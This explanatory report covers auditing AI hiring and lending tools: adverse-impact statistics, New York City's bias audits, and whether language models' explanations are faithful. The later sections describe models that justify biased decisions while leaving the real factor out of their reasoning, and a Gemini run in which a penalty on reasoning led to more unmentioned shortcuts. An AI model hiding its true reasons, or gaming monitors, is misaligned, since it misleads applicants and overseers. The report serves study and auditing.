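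This is a good result for a first draft that a developer will check. It probably overstates how well the method would work in general, because the researchers chose popular models with long, detailed cards. Only 231 of the 926 English-language cards they found for the top 1,000 models had at least 1,000 words of description. The quality of the drafts also depended heavily on whether the model had an associated paper. The models that most need cards are those whose developers have written nothing about them, but a language model has the least material for drafting those cards.

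The drafts resembled the human-written cards least in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, found a related problem while building a collection of 2,541 reference cards for models and datasets. Three language models drafted each card, and their sections on ethical considerations agreed closely, mainly because the source documents contained so little on the subject. When the researchers tested other language models on the collection, they also found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source.

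A developer who wants every box filled may therefore get guesses in some of them. It would be safer to let the language model draft the factual sections and leave a blank wherever the records contain no reason for a choice. Rearranging an existing card is safer still. In the same 48-model study, a tool that only moved text into a standard template lost a median of 4.5 percent of the original information and rarely invented anything.

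Automated checks that look only for completeness do not catch false statements. The graders in *AI Transparency Atlas* gave the top mark to information that was substantive, specific and actionable, but did not test whether it was true. If one language model writes a card and another grades it, a precise but made-up limitation could score higher than an honest "we have not tested this".

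## How to test documents against behaviour

A document can be complete, specific and wrong, so someone has to compare it with what the system does. An auditor can do this in five steps:

1. Turn each sentence of the document into a prediction about the system's behaviour.
2. Choose the unit of analysis, which is the level at which to count results. It could be one job, one employer, or all of a vendor's customers together.
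3. Get the data or access that each prediction requires.
4. Run the tests, after deciding what result would count against the document.
5. Report a result for every sentence, including the ones that nobody could test.

The CV firm's weak entry, which praised its ratings and promised fairness, gives an idea of the first step.

| Sentence in the document | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The firm removed names and addresses. | Two CVs that differ only in name and address get the same score. | Submit a few hundred such pairs. |
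| The model identifies high performers. | Among people the firm hired, those with higher scores do better work. | Compare the scores with anonymous marked work. |
| The firm took care to ensure fairness. | None | Report the sentence as untestable. |

The tool could pass the first test and still put country candidates at a disadvantage, since the names of schools and past employers also suggest where someone lives. In that case, the auditor should report the sentence about names and addresses as true, then measure the gap between town and country candidates separately.

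### A vendor that published its results

The second step is easy to overlook, and it can reverse the result. The best-documented example is pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to large employers. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics' models scored between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

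Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, the employer picked at least 50 current employees, and pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how they played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, on average 58 percent of applicants for a position. A human was unlikely to look at the other applications, because the average position attracted 2,404 applicants. The model predicted how closely applicants resembled the chosen employees, which may or may not correlate with doing the job well.

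pymetrics had said more about bias than most vendors do. It aimed to remove bias from every model it built. Its researchers published selection rates for many demographic groups, and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US employment standards. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics paid for, inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid disadvantaging any group.

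### The four-fifths calculation

Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The ratios below are for all the applications pooled and compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group.

| Group | Recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 56.8 ÷ 58.3 = 0.97 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 53.3 ÷ 58.3 = 0.91 |
| Black | 52.5% | 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90 |

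Every ratio is well above 0.8, so the independent researchers confirmed the vendor's published finding. An auditor who checked only these ratios would have passed the tool.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, since their purpose is to find out whether a particular employer's hiring for that job disadvantages a group. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they used a standard test:

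z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 White applicants (60 percent) and 22 of 50 Black applicants (44 percent). The impact ratio is 0.73 and z is 2.04, so the position meets the definition of adverse impact. With half as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.73, but z would drop to 1.44 and the position would no longer meet the definition. A small employer can therefore have a very low ratio without meeting it.

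| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants as often as they recommended the most selected group for the same position, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications, an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

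### How pooling hid the gap

An auditor who averages results across jobs will find a small gap when most jobs have none and the rest have a large one. In an invented example, a vendor screens 100 White and 100 Black applicants for each of four jobs.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 | 31 | 0.52 |
| Driver | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
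| Cashier | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Packer | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| All four | 240 of 400 | 211 of 400 | 0.88 |

Pooling can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions, as averages did for women and men in the study of AI-written résumés. In the pymetrics data, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation, because very few positions had adverse impact against White applicants.

Averages hid adverse impact even when similar jobs were grouped together. In management jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 15 percent of the positions tested had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which the average fell below 0.8, and it did so for both Black and Asian applicants.

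The study of seven models could easily have missed the gap too. If 10.6 percent of a vendor's models have adverse impact, a random sample of seven will include none of them about 46 percent of the time. An auditor would need to test 27 models to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The study also looked at how pymetrics had trained the models, not at their results for real applicants. A model can treat groups equally in the data its developer checked it on but unequally among the people who later apply.

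None of this makes the vendor's documents false. The pooled figures were correct, and a company can sincerely aim to remove bias and fail. The documents were weak because "we aim to remove bias from each model" is not a testable prediction. An auditor could restate it as "no position has adverse impact against any group", which the data contradict.

### Many tests and missing answers

An auditor who runs hundreds of tests at the usual 5 percent level will flag some positions by chance. Before correcting for this, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions, or 17.6 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduced that to 82. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets stricter thresholds for the stronger ones. With 772 tests, the first result must have a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 772, the second below 2 × 0.05 ÷ 772, and so on. The auditor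 then counts every result down to the last one that passes as significant. On average, no more than 5 percent of the significant results will be false alarms.

The corrected figure is better for assessing the vendor as a whole. It's less suitable for a single employer with one position, which needs only one test and so no correction. Some of the 54 positions that dropped out might therefore still interest a regulator investigating an individual employer.

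Missing data are a bigger problem. About 62 percent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups in the table, often because the employer had not let pymetrics ask. For Black applicants, 974 of the 1,746 positions went untested. The researchers did not guess anyone's race, and they expect their counts to be too low. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected, since some untested positions must have had adverse impact too. But the percentages could be too high or too low if people who stated their race did better or worse at the games than people of the same race who didn't.

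### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether the same people were rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation at all. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. A more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate also found far more repeated rejection than chance would produce. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so a rejection by one firm guaranteed a rejection by another.

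To find out whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 positions, chosen from those that similar people applied for, to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been unrelated to one another, 10 positions would have been enough.

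For comparison, the researchers used data from Kline, Rose and Walters's 2022 résumé experiment, in which repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. They suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having one vendor assess everyone. But Kline and his co-authors designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ, which weakens the comparison. Ten independent recruiters might reject a weak candidate for the same good reason. Without a separate measure of the applicants' ability, the researchers can't tell how much of the repeated rejection came from the shared vendor.

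### No comparison with human screeners

The pymetrics study shows racial disparity and correlated rejection. It does not compare the tool with human screeners for the same jobs, so it cannot show whether adopting the software made the employers' hiring more or less biased. A summary of the study, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, nevertheless claims that such tools "increase racial bias". It also reports that 26 percent of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the study, 26 percent is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, and the share of applicants is 30.7 percent.

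The paper mentions that Kline and his co-authors found discrimination against Black applicants in 7 percent of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 10.6 percent at pymetrics, because it comes from matched applications that differed in the name, while the pymetrics figure comes from real people who may have differed in many ways.

For the same reason, adverse impact is not proof of bias. The researchers had no evidence on how well the scores predicted job performance. They also could not tell whether pymetrics had passed over a less discriminatory model that would have served employers equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not necessarily mean the employer has broken the law.

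### New York City's bias audits

New York City has made this kind of calculation compulsory. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with the impact ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, and must notify candidates who live in the city. Enforcement began in July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

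The law sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

Employers and vendors published only nineteen audits in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

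The law may not apply to many employers. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters' judgement counts for more, conclude that it needs no audit, and publish nothing. An outsider can't tell that employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation that other researchers have called "null compliance". The exemption also makes sense only if human judgement makes a difference, and Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment gives reason to doubt that it does.

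Employers covered by the law can publish pooled results. In the rule's example, a vendor supplies data from several employers for a single table. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data, but the department says in its answers that the companies whose data are pooled need not have been hiring for the same type of position. pymetrics could have met this standard with its ratio of 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 percent of the audits, and they often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Several employers' audits of tools from HireVue, another large vendor, contained identical figures, apparently from the same analysis.

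When an auditor decides there is too little real data, the rule allows test data instead and sets no requirements for its quality. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats applicants.

Missing answers affect these audits as well. In the rule's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White ones, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. A note adds that the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If *x* of them were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants must lie between these limits:

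170 ÷ (390 + *x*) and (170 + *x*) ÷ (390 + *x*)

If all 250 were Black, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. If the unknown group had the same racial mix as everyone else, which is more realistic, about 38 of them were Black and the ratio could be as low as 0.77, which is below the four-fifths line. Gerchick and colleagues applied both assumptions to the published audits that stated how many people were missing. Under the extreme assumption, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, and under the realistic one, 28 percent. These are worst cases, since they assume that the tool selected none of the missing people in the group. The department forbids auditors to fill the gaps by inferring people's race, which prevents errors from wrong guesses but leaves the uncertainty caused by missing data.

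For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that conducts such audits, object that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose that 50 of 100 town candidates and 50 of 100 country candidates score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are from the town and 4 from the country. The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1, although the ratio among those interviewed would be 0.25. An auditor should use the employer's cut-off.

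*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rule doesn't settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes that the auditor check the organisation's own analysis of group differences against set criteria, and also examine its governance and risk assessment. This is more thorough than a table of ratios, but the criteria need to include a check for whether the organisation pooled data from different jobs.

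Enforcement has been weak. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* says it relies on complaints, and applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general, and it could turn to hiring tools.

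A legal duty to measure bias was supposed to stop employers from gaining an advantage by not checking for it. In New York, it does this only for employers that accept that the law covers them. Even those employers can combine results across jobs, which hides job-by-job differences.

### What each kind of access can show

What an auditor can test depends on what the developer or employer hands over.

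| Access | What the auditor can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents alone | Whether the claims are specific, complete and consistent with each other | Whether they are true of the system |
| Queries (the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs) | Whether changing one detail changes the result | How the system treats the people who really apply |
| Outcome data (records of real decisions) | Gaps between groups, job by job | What causes the gaps, and whether another design would narrow them |
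| Full access (the model, its training data, its development records and the means to retrain it) | Whether the developer did what the rationale describes, and what each design choice changed | How the system performs in use, unless the auditor also has outcome data |

Readers can find some errors from the documents alone. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the selection rate in a table did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. But for the hospital tool, an auditor would have needed patients' records to find out whether cost reflected need.

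Queries are good at detecting small effects. Knowledge at Wharton describes a later stage, covering 11 language models, of the research behind *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. Ordinary impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Swapping only the names and pronouns in the same application materials removed every other difference between applicants, and this revealed effects that were often just a few percentage points.

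The same method would have been of little use on pymetrics. Its models received measurements of how someone had played a game, with no name or pronoun to swap. An auditor could have altered the measurements but would not have known which alterations corresponded to race, and so would have needed the results of real applicants to find the disparity.

Outcome data alone do not show what caused a disparity. Bommasani and colleagues could count the positions with adverse impact, but without the development records they could not tell whether the games, the choice of employees or the training method was responsible. An auditor able to retrain the models could test these factors by changing one at a time. The hospital researchers did something similar when they trained models on different targets.

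Auditors still need outcome data when they have more access to the model. The researchers who inspected seven pymetrics models learned how the company had trained them, which they could not have learned from the outcome records. But the outcome records showed gaps that the training constraints had failed to prevent. An auditor who can negotiate for only one kind of access should choose it based on the disputed claim. The auditor would need development records to check "We constrained every model during training" and outcome data to check "our tool does not disadvantage Black applicants."

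### What the auditor must document

An audit report is also a document, and readers need to be able to check it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that auditors publish the context of their work under six headings. For each, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits. A card for the pymetrics study might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
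|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities |
| What they evaluated | pymetrics' recommendations for 1,746 positions, December 2018 to December 2022 |
| How they evaluated it | Impact ratios and significance tests for each position with at least 30 applicants who stated their race, corrected for multiple tests |
| Access and resources | Scores, recommendations, game results and self-reported race, but no view of how pymetrics developed its models |
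| Integrity | pymetrics supplied the data. It could ask for the removal of confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings. |
| Review and communication | Published at a 2026 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency |

The access entry explains why the study doesn't assess less discriminatory alternatives. The integrity entry matters because a vendor that can choose its auditor, or block a bad result, may publish only good results. An audit card should also state what would make the findings out of date. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022 and the data end that December, so the 10.6 percent figure may not describe any tool now on sale.

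Auditors often leave these details out. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, from developers and outside bodies. Only 7 specified the evaluators' access and resources, and only 3 covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None indicated when its results would expire. The researchers scored whether the reports mentioned each subject, not how good the evaluations were, and the reports mostly concerned general-purpose models, not hiring tools. A card also takes time to write, and an auditor can fill it in falsely.

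An audit card can disclose a limit without removing it. The agreement with pymetrics barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended on 31 December 2025. They published their method in detail, but anyone who doubts the count of 82 positions would have to ask the vendor for the records.

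## What a model's own explanations and internals add

Developers can't write down the computation behind a single decision, because they don't know it. But anyone can ask a language model why it rejected an applicant, and many models write a reasoning trace before they decide. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also study the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Any of these might reveal a bias the developer didn't know about, as long as the information is accurate.

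### How to test an explanation

The standard test of whether an explanation is faithful is to change one factor, see whether the answer changes, and see whether the explanation gives that factor as a reason. Suppose the CV firm switches to a language model that reads each application, writes out its reasoning and answers "interview" or "reject". An auditor who wants to know whether addresses matter could do the following:

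1. Take 1,000 applications and make two copies of each, one with a town address and one with a country address.
2. Run both copies through the model, and keep the decisions and the reasoning.
3. Find the pairs in which the two copies got different decisions, and count how many favoured each address.
4. Read the reasoning in those pairs, and count how often the model gave the address as a reason.

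Say the decisions differ in 60 pairs, of which 45 favour the town address and 15 the country one. If the address had no systematic effect, the split would be close to 30 and 30. McNemar's test, which researchers use for paired results like these, gives

z = (45 − 15) ÷ √(45 + 15) = 3.9

The test statistic is well above 1.96, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A town address raises the interview rate by (45 − 15) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the address appeared as a reason in only 6 of the 60 pairs, the model's explanations usually leave out something that affects its decisions.

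The third step matters because trivial changes in wording can also change a language model's answer. A split of 30 and 30 would suggest that the model is erratic, not that it prefers town applicants.

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the sample questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, the models justified stereotyped answers without referring to the stereotype.

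Changing only one factor can be difficult. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of "Person 1 is a gay man", which states both a sexual orientation and a gender. Deleting the whole phrase would remove both, so a tester interested in gender has to write "Person 1 is gay". Names are even harder, since a first name can suggest race, age and social class at once.

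### Biases missing from the reasoning

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the test. A language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision. It then writes pairs of applications that differ in one factor, and another model checks whether the tested model's reasoning used that factor to justify the decision. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. The researchers report a factor as an unmentioned bias if its effect is statistically significant and the tested model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

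They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows the main demographic biases that the models' reasoning mostly left out.

| Task | Group favoured | Models affected | Effect on acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 points |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
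| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 points |

A model's explanation can mislead, as it did for two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

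The search also turned up factors that a developer might not have thought to test. Two models approved more loans when the application was written formally, and one favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it. A lender has to know about the effect of tone before it can decide whether tone may be taken into account.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret biases and told it not to reveal them in its reasoning. The method found 34 of 40. When they told the model to state its biases openly, the method correctly set all 40 aside. The method is less reliable at isolating one factor. A quality check threw out 42 percent of the suggested factors because the edited applications also differed in other ways, and some flawed pairs probably got through. The hiring test also used only one job, in software engineering.

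Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographics far more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it typically noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers count such a disclaimer as a mention, so their method would miss a model that calls a factor irrelevant and then relies on it.

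Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger effects in hiring. Their prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in simple tests this worked. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. In one such setting, Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either.

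### What a trace can and can't reveal

A trace can still expose a bias. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) includes two traces in which Qwen3-32B estimates the incomes of people who differ only in sex. The model reaches different answers, and its reasoning is openly gendered. Such a passage is good evidence of a problem, but an auditor learns much less from not finding one, because the models in the hiring and loan tests wrote reasoning with no sign of bias for biased decisions.

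Pan and colleagues also tested whether writing a trace makes decisions fairer. Three models predicted people's income, reoffending or credit default, once with a trace and once without. The researchers changed each person's sex or race and counted how often the prediction changed.

| | Same prediction with a trace | Different prediction with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction without a trace | 37,208 pairs | 3,508 pairs |
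| Different prediction without a trace | 620 pairs | 68 pairs |

Writing a trace removed 620 differences and created 3,508. The share of pairs with different predictions rose from 1.7 to 8.6 percent.

The average gap between groups barely moved, so this is weaker evidence that reasoning makes models more biased than it first appears. The gap grew in four of the nine combinations of model and task, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, and never changed by more than 3.5 points. Many of the new differences must therefore have cancelled out. One possible reason is that any small edit can send a long chain of reasoning in another direction. This could happen even though the models always chose the most likely next word, which rules out random sampling as the cause. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as an application number, would show how many predictions change because of this instability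 alone. The instability would still be unfair to the individuals affected, but it is a different fault from favouring one group.

The distinction may also explain why studies disagree about reasoning. Karvonen and Marks measured average gaps, as most earlier audits did. In one of their settings, asking for reasoning eliminated the racial gap, but the gap came back when they told the models to be highly selective.

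Tests that plant a cue in the prompt provide more encouraging evidence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mention such cues significantly more often than other models. But users may never see the mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared how often models acknowledged a planted cue in their reasoning traces and in their final answers.

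| Model | Acknowledged in the trace | Acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages come from a keyword search, so they are only approximate. The study's results also vary with the scoring method. Overall faithfulness was 69.7 percent when a language model judged the responses and 82.6 percent under a different automated method. Even so, the gap for the last three models is too large to dismiss. An applicant who gets only the final answer may miss most of what the trace would have revealed.

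A high score for disclosing planted hints doesn't mean that a model will disclose the influence of race as reliably. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning traces are more faithful when a model needs the intermediate steps to solve a problem. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide first and give acceptable reasons afterwards. Training might also discourage models from giving race as a reason, but not from mentioning a hint. Auditors should therefore test faithfulness on the factor and task in dispute instead of relying on a general score.

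### Training that rewards clean reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a training penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures from the report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong.

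Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, the experiment was small, was not part of any released model, and concerned shortcuts rather than social bias.

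The same thing could happen if a regulator rewarded tidy explanations, for example by marking down hiring tools whose reasoning refers to race. Of the seven models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, Grok would probably do worst, because it discusses demographics most openly. Models whose reasoning doesn't mention their biases would pass. A vendor could improve a poor score by training its model to stop mentioning race. That would be cheaper than making the model's decisions fairer, and it would make the remaining bias harder to find.

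It would be safer for a regulator to score the decisions, using matched pairs of applications, and not the reasoning, so that auditors can still learn from it. The developer's rationale should also state whether any reward or penalty in training depended on the reasoning, because an auditor needs to know this when a trace shows no problems. Dragan and Popa present the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

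A model might write acceptable reasoning even without such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control what they write in their traces, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the test existed. Future traces may also cover less of the computation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch story, reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

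### Finding race and gender inside a model

An auditor who can't rely on what a model writes might look at its computation. Each layer of a language model turns every word or part of a word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They often treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Moving the point in that direction makes the model treat the text it is reading as more about the concept, and moving it the opposite way has the opposite effect.

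Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce bias. At each layer of the model, they did the following for race, and then the same for gender:

1. They ran the model on short artificial scenarios about people with White-sounding or Black-sounding names, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, then rescaled the result so that numbers which vary a lot anyway would not dominate. This gave the direction.
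3. They measured where each group's average fell along that direction, and took the midpoint.
4. While the model read real résumés, they moved every set of activations to the midpoint along that direction and left the rest unchanged.

For one attribute, the last step is

new activations = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

where *v* is the original list of numbers, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *v* · *u* is the position of *v* along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. Suppose the average is 2 for White-sounding names and 6 for Black-sounding ones, so the midpoint is 4. An applicant at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end up at 4, and the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart.

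They tested the method on four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. With realistic company details in the prompt, Mistral had favoured Black candidates by 11 points despite instructions not to discriminate. With the method applied, the gaps in all four models were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5.

The method also worked when the résumés didn't state the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black institutions. Colleges differ in prestige and in other ways, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. But the adjustment, which was based only on names in artificial scenarios, greatly reduced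 the gap, which is good evidence that they were. Removing names, as the CV firm did, would not have been enough to prevent this bias.

This evidence is stronger than a model's explanation because the decisions changed when the researchers changed part of the computation. A developer can also record in a rationale which direction they adjusted, in which layers, and how the gap on matched résumés changed.

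The adjustment lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. It also changed the average acceptance rate by up to 1.8 points in settings where the models had shown no bias. A simpler version, which set the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

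The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. Karvonen and Marks found biased decisions in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but applied their remedy only to the open models. They treated race as Black or White and gender as male or female, and their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. Someone has to suspect a bias before looking for its direction in the activations. For example, the names in the scenarios would not have led anyone to the preference for formal language in loan applications. The method can remove a preference without explaining how the model acquired it, so a developer who wants to fix the training data still has to find the cause separately.

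### A stated reason as evidence

Few auditors can examine a model's internals, so it matters how much they can learn from its stated reasons. *Follow the Norm* treats these reasons as a kind of testimony, even when the model generates them after the decision.

In one experiment, researchers trained two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary rules about fairness and cheating and the other on self-interested reversals of those rules. They gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that an unqualified candidate got a job through favouritism. Two people classified samples of the models' explanations without knowing which version had written them. About 85 percent of those from the reversed version of Llama relied on self-interest, whereas the original Llama mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. The explanations also reused vocabulary from the training data. For a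 set of chosen keywords, frequency in the reversed training data correlated with frequency in the resulting explanations at between 0.81 and 0.90.

So an explanation can reflect how a developer trained a model, which would help an auditor who has no access to the training data. But in the same experiment, a prompt was enough to hide the effect of training. When the prompt told the reversed Llama to be honest and fair, every explanation in the sample cited moral principles. When a prompt pushed the original Llama the other way, 85 percent of its explanations relied on self-interest, about the same share as after the reversed training. An auditor who read only the explanations could not tell bad training from a bad prompt. According to the paper, behaviour depends on both, so organisations should document the training data and disclose the instructions in use.

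Some of the shared vocabulary may also reflect style, because a single language model wrote all the reversed rules and its scenarios were more than twice as long as the ordinary ones. However, the phrases that best distinguished the two sets of training data ranked in roughly the opposite order in the models' output.

The experiment shows that training influences the explanation. It doesn't show that the explanation accurately describes what influenced the decision, which is a more basic problem for anyone concerned with bias. In the loan case, Claude gave debt as its reason. A rejected applicant who believed this would have gathered evidence about their finances and never learned that a sentence about religion had changed the decision.

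The stated reason is still useful because it can be tested. If Claude rejected an applicant because their debts were too high, it should also have rejected the matched applicant, who had the same finances, but it did not. Neither explanation reveals the bias on its own, but together they show that Claude judged the same debts by two different standards. If an employer or lender keeps every explanation, such comparisons are possible even when the explanations came after the decisions.

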